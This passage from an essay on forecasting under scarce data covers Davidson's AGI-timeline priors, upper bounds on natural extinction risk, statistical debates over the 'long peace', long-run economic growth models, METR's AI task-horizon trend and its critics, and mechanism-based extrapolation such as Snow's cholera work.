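The best-known use of this method in AI forecasting is Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), where the event that had not happened yet was the arrival of AGI. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and received only yearly news of how much effort was going into research and whether anyone had built AGI. He set out to estimate what probability this person, in 2021, could reasonably give to AGI by 2036.

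The rule of succession gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI within 16 years. After 64 years without success, the chance of 16 more years without it was 65/81, or 80 percent. Davidson rejected this result because the same rule would have given a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 percent in the first ten. Those figures would have seemed absurd to anyone who knew that ambitious research projects take a long time. The rule's answer also depends on the unit of time. The chance of success in the first ten years is 83 percent when counting in two-year periods and 99 percent when counting in months.

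His replacement has four inputs:

- the chance of success in the first trial;
- how quickly failures lower that chance;
- the date when serious attempts began;
- what counts as a trial, such as a calendar year, a year of one researcher's work or a given increase in computing power.

The first input matters most. Davidson chose it by looking at reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 advances, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out goals that researchers never reached, so it probably makes success look too easy. He settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value, and called all of his arguments for this range fairly weak.

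If each calendar year counts as a trial, 1 in 300 gives a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Counting trials by researchers' work instead gives 8 percent, and counting them by computing power gives 15 percent, because Davidson expected both to grow quickly, producing many trials in a few years. He then averaged several versions using weights he set by intuition, with some weight on AGI being impossible. His central estimates were 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100, though he thought anything from 1 to 18 percent was plausible for 2036.

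Davidson also concluded that decades of failure were only weak evidence that AGI was far away. If the chance of success in the first year of research was 1 in 300, the 64 failed years lowered the yearly chance only to 1 in 364. Someone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5 percent must have expected, before any research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

Progress in AI has since made these estimates out of date. Davidson deliberately left out evidence of how close researchers were to AGI and how fast they were approaching it, although he acknowledged that some people consider this the most important evidence. Six more years without AGI would lower his central yearly chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, and no improvement in AI systems during those years could raise it. This was a defensible way to get a starting point in 2021, but by the end of 2026 it leaves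 out most of what a forecaster knows. Davidson has since turned to questions about causes. Forethought's page on him lists a 2026 article arguing that data shortages will slow but not prevent an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway progress once AI improves AI.

The method is still useful for disasters that give no warning, and Davidson's question about what to count as a trial matters there too. Suppose the use of AI agents doubles every year for ten years without a catastrophe. Counting each year as a trial gives ten trials. But if each task is a trial, the eleventh year alone will contain slightly more trials than the first ten combined, so the whole record is equivalent to about one year of use at the eleventh year's rate. A forecaster who thinks the danger comes from use rather than the passage of time should find those ten years much less reassuring.

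### What 200,000 years of survival show

The record of human survival is long enough to be informative even with a weak prior. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses it to put an upper bound on the extinction risk from all natural causes together, including ones nobody has identified.

They assumed a constant annual extinction rate, *μ*, so the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). Anatomically modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long is about one in a million. At 1 in 100 million a year, their baseline for comparison, survival is almost certain. They therefore considered it nearly guaranteed that the true rate is below 1 in 14,000 a year.

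This is an unusually strict standard. If survival need only be ten times less probable than under the baseline, the limit falls to 1 in 87,000 a year. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000. Even the weakest of these limits, 1 in 14,000, means a natural risk of at most about 0.7 percent a century.

#### Could survivors be misled?

One objection is that only a species that has survived can study its own history. If species take a very long time to develop science, every scientist will find a long record of survival, even if most such species die out early. The record would then be misleading, because no scientists exist to observe the short records.

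Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with four models of how early humans became capable of studying their past:

1. One chance step, such as the origin of language, is equally likely to occur in any year.
2. One chance step becomes more likely over time, for example as the population grows.
3. Several chance steps have to occur in sequence.
4. The change always takes a fixed amount of time.

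In the first model, the bias is small: even if the step would normally take billions of years, the strict limit rises only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. If species typically died out after 1,000 years and the step typically took a million, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually early, typically after about 1,000 years, and their scientists would find a short record. Humans have found a long record, which is still evidence against a high extinction rate.

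The second and third models allow more bias, but the bias becomes severe only if an early start is almost impossible. In the third model, for example, a high extinction rate could produce a record as long as ours only if there were about 16 steps in sequence, and the chance of completing them within 10,000 years would then be less than one in a trillion.

In the fourth model, the objection succeeds completely. If science always takes 200,000 years to develop, every species that has just developed it will have survived for 200,000 years, whatever the extinction rate, so we can learn nothing about that rate from the record.

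Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model because biological and cultural change always involves some chance. If the extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years would be less than one in 200 million. They ask why anyone who accepts such luck should rule out science developing early. They also note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is good evidence that the timing of cultural change varies, but weaker evidence that the ability to date fossils could have developed early.

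Their cross-checks are more convincing because other species' extinctions had little effect on whether humans would develop science. The highest estimate they found for a typical mammal is 1.8 extinctions per million years, far below the limit. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. By a generous count, there have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

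Volcanoes are a harder case because one estimate puts large eruptions at one every 17,000 years, close to the strict limit. But the worst eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, does not seem to have brought humanity near extinction. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

#### Why new risks get no such guarantee

The limit applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, so our record of surviving them is roughly 2,500 times shorter than our record of surviving asteroids, and the limit it supports is weaker by the same factor. Advanced AI has no long record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues caution against dismissing the risks of certain technologies, including AGI.

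"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" argues that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but acknowledges that this is more speculative. Its main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, Kennedy's lower figure implies an extinction risk that year more than four times the paper's strict limit for natural risks. The calculation depends on Kennedy's impression and the assumed share of one in a thousand. It shows that a high risk is compatible with what people knew at the time, but is only weak evidence that the risk was high.

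The limit can still help assess old dangers that modern conditions have made worse. Someone who claims that natural diseases now have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year has to explain how modern conditions, such as air travel, have made them at least 14 times as dangerous. With the limit of 1 in 870,000, the factor is 870. A similar argument about AI would need to start from an older danger, such as fraud or war, and would not cover dangers that only AI can create.

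### Has war declined since 1945?

Wars fall between the two extremes, because there are enough of them to count but few very large ones. In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the decades after the Second World War the "long peace" because the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided all-out war with each other, though there were many smaller wars. Researchers disagree about whether the world has become more peaceful or has merely been lucky, so forecasters who treat the long peace as evidence that people learn to live with dangerous technology would be relying on a disputed interpretation.

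#### Clauset's case for luck

Clauset concluded in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) that the chance of a large war between states had not detectably changed in 200 years. He explains the method in a later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). The method builds on the work of Lewis Fry Richardson, who proposed that wars begin at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process) and that their sizes follow a power law, so very large wars are rare but much less rare than a bell curve would imply.

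Clauset found that both patterns fitted the 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War, a standard database. A new war began every 1.9 years on average. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, his fitted curve implies that about 30 of every hundred wars above a given size are more than ten times that size. With sizes this uneven, decades of small wars can pass before an enormous one, even if the underlying risk has not changed.

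He defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen occurred from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether luck could explain the difference, he simulated many alternative histories. In each, he kept the real starting dates of the 95 wars but drew every war's size at random from the real sizes. A period at least as long and as calm as the long peace appeared in 62 percent of these histories, and periods as violent as 1914 to 1939 appeared in 11 percent.

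Clauset then calculated how long the postwar pattern would have to last before it became statistically significant, meaning that fewer than 5 percent of simulated histories would match it. If large wars continued to begin about every 12.8 years, this would take another 100 to 140 years. If none began after 2003, the pattern would become significant only a few decades sooner.

Clauset says that the analysis can rule out a dramatic change but not a smaller one, and that the test probably needs so long partly because there have been so few large wars. Violence may also have fallen in Europe while rising elsewhere, leaving the world total about the same.

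#### How the null hypothesis changes the answer

A statistical test checks whether the data justify rejecting a null hypothesis, which here is the assumption that nothing has changed. That assumption can reasonably be stated in several ways, and Clauset's counts give a different result for each.

If large wars had continued at the pre-1940 rate, there would have been about ten between 1940 and 2003. A Poisson calculation gives a 5 percent chance of five or fewer. Estimating one constant rate from the whole period, including the peace, lowers the expected number to 8.5 and raises the chance of five or fewer to 15 percent. Clauset's figure is higher, at 62 percent, because his simulations count a calm period at any point in the history, not just after 1940.

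The 5 percent figure overstates the evidence for a change, because people chose the starting date after seeing what followed, and starting in 1940 instead of 1939 leaves out the Second World War. But the 62 percent figure understates it, because the invention of nuclear weapons and the founding of the United Nations were reasons to look for a change around 1945, whatever happened later.

A likelihood ratio doesn't require a threshold. Clauset's counts are about 3.3 times as probable if the rate of large wars halved in 1940 as if it stayed constant. A reader who started at even odds between the two would move to about 77 percent for the halving, or somewhat less after allowing for the convenient starting date. The evidence therefore favours a decline, though it is far from statistically significant.

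Other researchers estimated the date of any change from the data. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) used the same database but modelled wars of all sizes instead of only the extreme ones. It found that war had been less stationary than earlier studies suggested, and that 1950 was the most likely point at which it became less deadly. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and MacKay, 2020) also found a change at 1950, another at 1910, and possibly others in the 1830s, 1930s and 1990s.

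The date is uncertain. PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* reports that an earlier analysis by members of the first team pointed to 1965. Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that the Korean War was the best guess but that the change could have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. He still saw a clear difference between the periods before and after the change. A few years can matter a lot because the Korean War began in 1950. A break at the end of that year puts the war in the violent period, while a break in 1945 puts it in the peaceful one.

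#### How the unit and the list change the answer

World population has grown about eightfold since the early nineteenth century, so a war that kills the same number of people now kills a smaller share of the population. A war that killed a million people then killed about 100 in every 100,000, while a war with the same death toll today would kill about 12.

Clauset objects to dividing by population for this reason. Doing so assumes that everyone in the world contributes equally to every war, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. But deaths per person are the right measure of how likely someone is to die in a war. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel compare this with murder, where rates and totals are both useful, for different purposes. In 2018, El Salvador's murder rate was more than 16 times India's, but India had more than 12 times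 as many murders.

In several studies, whether wars appear to have become smaller depends on whether deaths are adjusted for population. In earlier work, Spagat and van Weezel found a fall in the size of wars from 1950, but only when they measured size in deaths per 100,000 people. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, likewise found no evidence of decline in unadjusted war sizes. But the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no good evidence of a decline in either total or per-capita deaths, using a test that assumes a power law, as *Is War Less Deadly?* explains.

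Spagat and colleagues also think the Correlates of War list is badly incomplete. For years before 1920, it generally counts a war between states only if Britain or France recognised both sides. The list therefore has no wars between states in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa from 1816 to 1913, which makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful and hides any later decline in war. Spagat and colleagues used Project Mars, a newer database of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 that does not require the combatants to be states.

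This changed the result considerably. From 1800 to 1950, wars began at a rate of 1.34 a year, which predicts about 82 for the following 61 years, but there were 49. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few would be less than 1 in 10,000. For wars above the median size, the corresponding chance was about 3 percent. For the largest quarter of wars, there was no good evidence of a decline in absolute terms, but the test was too weak to detect a moderate one. Even for wars above the median size, it would miss a 30 percent fall more than half the time.

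The choice of prior also mattered. With a prior based on 1800 to 1950, Spagat and colleagues got a 91 percent probability that wars of all sizes had become less frequent, and with one based on 1900 to 1950, a period with fewer wars but some enormous ones, they got 79 percent.

| Question | What the researchers counted | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could an unchanging process produce a period this calm? | Large interstate wars, by total battle deaths (Clauset) | Yes, in 62% of simulated histories |
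| When did war most likely become less deadly? | Battle deaths in interstate wars of all sizes (Nygård and colleagues) | Around 1950, though the date is uncertain |
| Have wars begun less often since 1950? | Conventional wars of all sizes (Spagat and colleagues) | Almost certainly |
| Have the largest wars begun less often since 1950? | The largest quarter, by total battle deaths (Spagat and colleagues) | Unclear, because there are too few |
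| Have wars that kill a large share of humanity begun less often since 1950? | Conventional wars, by deaths per 100,000 people (Spagat and colleagues) | Probably, except for the very largest |

These answers are compatible, because wars can become less frequent while the chance that any one of them grows enormous stays the same. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) give a reason to take that possibility seriously in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*. Using yearly death counts from 1946 to 2008, they found that wars become very large mainly by escalating after they have started. In any year, fighting was about as likely to become ten times deadlier as ten times less deadly. Civil wars tended to calm down once they were very large. Wars between states showed no such tendency, but the data included only 22 of them.

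A forecaster estimating how often wars will begin over the next few decades can therefore put considerable weight on the decline since 1950. But forecasting a catastrophe requires knowing about the largest wars, for which the evidence is weakest. The long peace is some evidence that the risk of an enormous war has fallen, but it cannot show that the risk is now low.

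## Extending past transitions and trends over decades

Past conquests cannot supply the date that the conquest argument needs. Forecasters usually get dates by extending a trend. A trend may have dozens of data points, which makes it look better supported than a short list of events, but those points can all come from one case. Measuring a child's height every day for a year, for example, produces 365 data points about one child. If the child is seven years old, 1.2 metres tall and growing six centimetres a year, extending the trend will predict next year's height well, but it will also predict a height of three metres at age 37. Measuring a few adults would correct this error, while measuring the child more often would not.

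### Economic growth as a few sudden jumps

The longest trend used to forecast AI is the growth of the world economy. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used 54 estimates of world output, the earliest for two million years ago. He found that three periods of steady exponential growth fitted them well. Output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and every 909 years under farming. He estimated that it would double every 6.3 years once industry had fully taken over, though at the time it was doubling about every 15 years. He also added an earlier stage, the evolution of animals, in which the largest brains doubled in size every 34 million years.

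Each stage was therefore roughly 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before. Hanson calculated that if the next jump is similar, the economy will start doubling every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the final version of the paper, he wrote that history "weakly suggests" such a change within the next century.

The 54 estimates support a forecast only weakly, because they contain only three jumps. Suppose the jumps are independent draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The standard 95 percent prediction interval for the next doubling time then runs from three days to eight weeks. But Hanson warned that brain growth is not directly comparable, since it is not obviously growth in output. If brain growth is excluded, two jumps remain and the interval runs from 49 minutes to 12 years, with the upper end slower than the industrial rate.

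The date of the next jump depends even more on the comparison with brain evolution. If industry lasts for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the jump should have come in 1996 or 1976. Only the comparison with brain evolution gave a date that was still in the future, 2072. Hanson also counted the doublings differently, which gave 2067, 2075 and 2120.

His second model splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps. Its average error was 1.8 percent, against 1.7 percent for the first, so the two fit the data almost equally well. But the second model puts the next doubling time anywhere from about 18 days to four years.

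Hanson also checked what each model would have forecast from data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the following century. The second model forecast a 35-fold increase and the first, which he preferred, a 22-fold one. This is a good result for the second model, but the change it extended had already begun by 1900, so the test doesn't show whether anyone could have foreseen a new change.

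### Economic growth as one accelerating curve

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, treated the whole period since 10,000 BC as one process with random shocks. In his model, a larger economy grows faster because it can invest more in new ideas, and everyone can use each idea. His preferred fit makes the growth rate proportional to output to the power 0.55.

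Each doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so the next doubling takes 68 percent as long. World output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019, so the following doublings would take 13, 9, 6 years and so on. Infinitely many of them would fit into about 41 years, so output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model gives an earlier median year, 2047, partly because his curve rises faster than the economy recently has.

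Roodman thinks the result shows that growth is unstable and could surge or collapse. He considers AI the most plausible cause of a surge, but he does not expect infinite output.

The projected year also depends on the data used. When Roodman raised or lowered the older figures to allow for errors, the projected year moved only between 2043 and 2050. But it moved to 2175 when he used population instead of output, and to 2022, which has already passed, when he used another economist's output series that ends in 2000.

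In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a less technical account, Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700, before the industrial revolution, and simulated many paths to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of them. He then repeated the test, adding one data point at a time. Output in 1870 and 1913 was again above the 90th percentile, while every value since 1990 was low. If these were independent surprises, high and low values would be mixed, so three high values in a row look more like one event, industrialisation, measured at three dates.

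### Garfinkel's doubts about the ancient data

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, thinks the evidence cannot show that growth was accelerating before modern times, because most of the ancient figures are close to guesses. As far as he could tell, the estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC in a classic 1993 paper all derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman also notes that authors copied and adjusted each other's population figures, so their agreement is little evidence that the figures are accurate.

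Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution. But he thinks a single change in those centuries explains the record at least as well as a trend that had been running for thousands of years.

A commenter on his article concedes much of this. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for AD 1 would remove the apparent acceleration between ancient and medieval times. But the commenter points out that discarding bad data leaves people with their prior views and is not evidence that growth came in separate jumps. A model with several jumps also has more adjustable parameters than a smooth curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. And growth since 1500, the period with the best data, rose too gradually to fit the jumps well.

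Garfinkel is right about the data, and the commenter is right that bad data cannot establish a one-off change either. The choice between separate jumps and a continuous curve affects the forecast. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that separate jumps imply slower growth for now than a continuous curve does, perhaps followed by a much more abrupt change.

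| Reading of the past | Forecast | If one transition is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Separate jumps (Hanson) | Steady growth, then possibly a jump to doublings every one to three weeks | Without brain evolution, the range for the new doubling time widens from between 3 days and 8 weeks to between 49 minutes and 12 years. |
| One accelerating curve (Roodman) | Ever faster growth, with a median "explosion" in 2047 | Without the industrial revolution, the curve underestimates output in 1820. |
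| One modern speed-up (Garfinkel) | History gives little reason to expect another | Without the industrial revolution, no clear speed-up remains. |

### Old extrapolations that have come due

In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling at a regular rate and proposed a general law of acceleration, which he later extended to human thought. As Fisher and Severini recount, he predicted in 1909 that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. In 2025 the world economy was still growing by a few percent a year. AI advanced quickly that year, but Adams's forecast deserves little credit for that because coal production in 1904 gave him no evidence about computers.

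In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. The curve fitted the past remarkably well and reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, though they probably chose the exact day as a joke. The population growth rate peaked in 1968, eight years after they published, and had halved by 2020, although the 2,000 years of data had shown no sign of a slowdown.

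Forecasters who expect trends to flatten also make mistakes. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and forecast that it would level off near 72 percent of the population. It later reached about 92 percent, so the share offline was less than a third of what he expected. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but argues that a new, steeper one keeps taking over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. This may be true of computing so far, but his argument depends on a successor always arriving in time.

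Extrapolation worked well for chess. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards in their 1995 textbook. They extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. They had thirty years of data, were forecasting two years ahead, and could compare programs with Kasparov on the rating scale already used for human players.

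### Why early data cannot show where a curve will end

An S-shaped, or logistic, curve begins almost exactly like an exponential one. It is 1 percent below the matching exponential when it reaches 1 percent of its ceiling, and 20 percent below when it reaches 20 percent. If measurements have errors of about 20 percent, nobody can tell the two curves apart until growth reaches 20 percent of the ceiling. By then, the midpoint, where yearly gains start to shrink, is only two of the early doubling times away.

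Exponential growth can also be hard to tell from a straight line. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence that productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by constant amounts. Economists usually assume that it rises by a constant percentage. Starting from 100, adding 2 every year gives 110 after five years, while growing by 2 percent a year gives 110.4. After fifty years the figures are 200 and 269.

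### METR's trend in the length of software tasks

The best-known trend in AI forecasting comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of software tasks, and METR records how long they take when they succeed.
2. An AI model attempts each task, usually six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer for people. The length at which the model succeeds half the time is its *time horizon*.
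4. METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task, and it also does not mean that the model works for two hours.

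METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) updated the estimates using 228 tasks and 11 models that were at the frontier when released. The doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. It is 196 days when counting from 2019 (using older estimates for the earliest models), 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. The 11 models are far from 11 independent cases, because a few companies made most of them and built each on the methods of earlier ones.

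The choice of tasks also affects the trend. For the period since 2023, METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days, while the new set gave 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

#### What the critics dispute

Some criticisms affect the horizons much more than the trend. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. If those people all took twice as long as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human times and found that the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent. But it could not test whether METR had given the harder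 tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

A more serious problem is that the time a task takes a person may not be an even scale of its difficulty for AI. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, considers the very idea of measuring difficulty this way flawed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range after 2023, so some of the fast growth in time horizons since then may come from the unevenness of the scale.

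METR is also running out of hard tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thought would take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

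In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress remained exponential on some abilities, but the models did worse where the work required judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

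Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that work inside AI companies shows the same gap. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete reliably grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The record covers only four months at one company, but reliable performance on real tasks is closer to what most forecasters care about.

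METR chose not to fit an S-curve, partly because small changes in early data would give wildly different ceilings, which is a good reason. Its other reason is that it sees no sign of slowing, but this is weak because an S-curve would not show slowing at this stage either unless its ceiling were near.

### How the error grows

Suppose a forecaster starts from a 12-hour horizon and considers two of METR's doubling times, 131 and 196 days. After *t* days, the horizon is 12 × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours, where *d* is the doubling time. The table counts 40 hours as a working week and 2,000 as a working year.

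| Time ahead | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 131 days | Faster divided by slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 159 hours, or 4 working weeks | 572 hours, or 14 working weeks | 3.6 |
| 20 years | About 1 billion working years | About 370 trillion working years | About 370,000 |

Over two years, the forecasts differ by a factor of 3.6, and a company could plan for both. Over twenty years, they differ by a factor of 3.6 to the tenth power, or about 370,000. A small disagreement about the growth rate therefore becomes a very large disagreement about the result, even if growth stays exponential as both forecasts assume.

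The date at which a trend reaches a fixed level is much less sensitive. Reaching tasks of one working year takes 7.4 doublings, or 2.6 years at the faster rate and 4.0 years at the slower. The slower rate takes only 1.5 times as long, however far away the level is. Uncertainty about the starting point adds a fixed error. The interval from 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, or 16 months at the faster rate and 24 at the slower.

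A forecaster should generally extend a trend to estimate when it would reach a stated level, and give a range of dates. Those dates still assume that the trend continues.

### What has to stay the same

A trend can support a forecast over decades only if its causes keep operating. For most of history, better technology had meant more people. Von Foerster's population curve failed because, in most of the world, people began having fewer children as they became richer.

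A trend can also speed up when its causes change. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a METR investigation that found Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from Anthropic using its own AI for research. A forecast that extended the trend from years when people did nearly all the research would miss this effect.

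For a trend to continue, its inputs must also keep growing. If spending on a technology starts at a thousandth of world output and doubles every year, it will equal all of today's output after ten years. Hanson observed that processes growing much faster than the economy almost always slow down once the size of the economy limits them, though very rarely one transforms the economy instead. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that a smaller limit of this kind will slow AI in 2026 or 2027. Companies have been moving computing power into reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and they cannot keep raising its share indefinitely.

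People can sometimes keep a trend going deliberately. Moore's law began as an observation that the number of transistors on a chip followed a smooth curve. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, it predicted progress so well that the semiconductor industry adopted it in a formal plan. Forecasters who extended the trend were relying partly on companies' commitment to that plan, which was a good reason for confidence as long as the companies could afford to follow it.

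Finally, the measure has to keep its meaning. A chess rating meant much the same in 1997 as in 1965. But nobody has done a single task that takes a billion working years, so the twenty-year figures in the table do not describe a testable ability. World output could also change meaning. Roodman suggests that if AI systems do the accounting a century from now, they may include the welfare of artificial minds.

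The conquest argument depends on AI being far more capable by about 2050. The choice between METR's doubling times makes little difference to that premise, because even the slowest would allow about 45 doublings by then. The premise depends on whether growth continues for close to that long, and on whether AI that can complete very long software tasks would also surpass people at strategy, persuasion and government. Adding more models to METR's chart would not settle the second question.

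## Using a mechanism when there are few cases

A mechanism can support a forecast even when there are too few cases to estimate how often something happens. An engineer who finds that a bridge fell because road salt had rusted its bolts can say which other bridges are in danger, which she couldn't do if she knew only that one bridge in a thousand had fallen. The conquest argument needs this kind of support because few conquests are well recorded and AI has never taken control of a society.

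### How Snow traced cholera to water

In the mid-nineteenth century, many British public health experts thought that cholera spread through miasma, the smell of sewage. The mechanism was plausible, but acting on it did harm. According to *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, towns banned cesspits for a time and sent their refuse straight into rivers that people drank from.

John Snow had proposed a different mechanism in 1849, in which the poison multiplied in the gut, left the body in the patient's diarrhoea and was then swallowed by other people. In *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* (1856), he explained that he had relied on the early symptoms in the gut and on evidence that cholera passed from person to person, especially in crowded rooms where poor families cooked, ate and slept.

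If John Snow was right that cholera spread through water, neighbours who breathed the same air but drank different water could have very different death rates. The miasma theory predicted no such difference. At first the official statistics could not show which theory was right, because they recorded factors relevant to the miasma theory, such as the elevation of the land. William Farr, who published them, added the water supply only in 1853.

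South London had two main water companies. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company drew from the Thames at Battersea, where the river contained London's sewage, while the Lambeth Company had moved its intake upstream. Snow noted that districts with some Lambeth water had suffered slightly more than the others in the 1849 epidemic, before the move, but less in 1853.

In 1854 Snow compared individual households supplied by two water companies. *The role of natural experiments in hepatology research* explains that the companies' customers lived side by side and many did not know which company they used, so which company supplied each house was almost random. *Snow's "Grand Experiment"* reports 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall, and 37 per 10,000 supplied by Lambeth.

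Snow also investigated an outbreak around a pump in Broad Street, Soho. (McAllister treats this and the household comparison as one study, but they were separate.) In the Broad Street study, he traced the steps within a single case, which social scientists now call *process tracing*. He interviewed at least four people and consulted official records, according to *A p-value for Process Tracing and other N=1 Studies* (2023). One of the dead was a widow in Hampstead, a few miles away, who liked the pump's water so much that she had a cart bring her a bottle every day.

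One case like hers can be worth several ordinary ones. Suppose a woman in Hampstead had a 1 in 10 chance of catching cholera that week if the pump water carried it, but only a 1 in 1,000 chance if bad air did. The likelihood ratio is 100, whereas four cases with a ratio of 3 give only 81. (These figures are invented, and the ratio would be lower if Snow had ignored people who drank the water and stayed well.)

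Snow never identified the bacterium that causes cholera, but *Intervention and experiment* argues that he still found a cause, because a causal explanation doesn't have to describe the full mechanism. A forecaster can also use a mechanism with gaps, as long as the gaps are not where the new case is likely to differ from past cases.

### Carrying a mechanism over to a new case

An analogy that relies on a mechanism takes four steps:

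1. Name the mechanism, as a chain of causes.
2. Look inside the known case for evidence that each link was there.
3. List the conditions that each link needs.
4. Check each condition in the new setting.

An example in Khosrowi's *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019) shows why the last two steps matter. Suppose free insecticide-treated bed nets have reduced malaria in one country. The chain is that people receive nets, hang them properly, and so catch malaria less often. But in some places, people have used the nets for fishing. We could not predict this from a hundred successful trials in places where people hang their nets.

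The fourth step has a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle*. To be sure that the nets will work in a new country, we would have to know that people there hang them and that infections then fall. But if we knew that, we would not need the first country's results. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott describes Steel's answer, *comparative process tracing*. This method compares the two cases only at the stages where they are most likely to differ, preferably at a late stage that every route from cause to effect passes through. If the cause has the same effect at that stage in both cases, earlier differences do not matter.

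Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons that some moulds produce on food. They cause liver cancer in rats, but adult mice resist them. People who had eaten them had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes it too. A deliberate experiment on people would have been unethical, so researchers compared how rats, mice and humans process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same kind of mutation as the cells of living rats. The researchers concluded that the rat was the better guide to humans, without having to trace the whole process in a living person.

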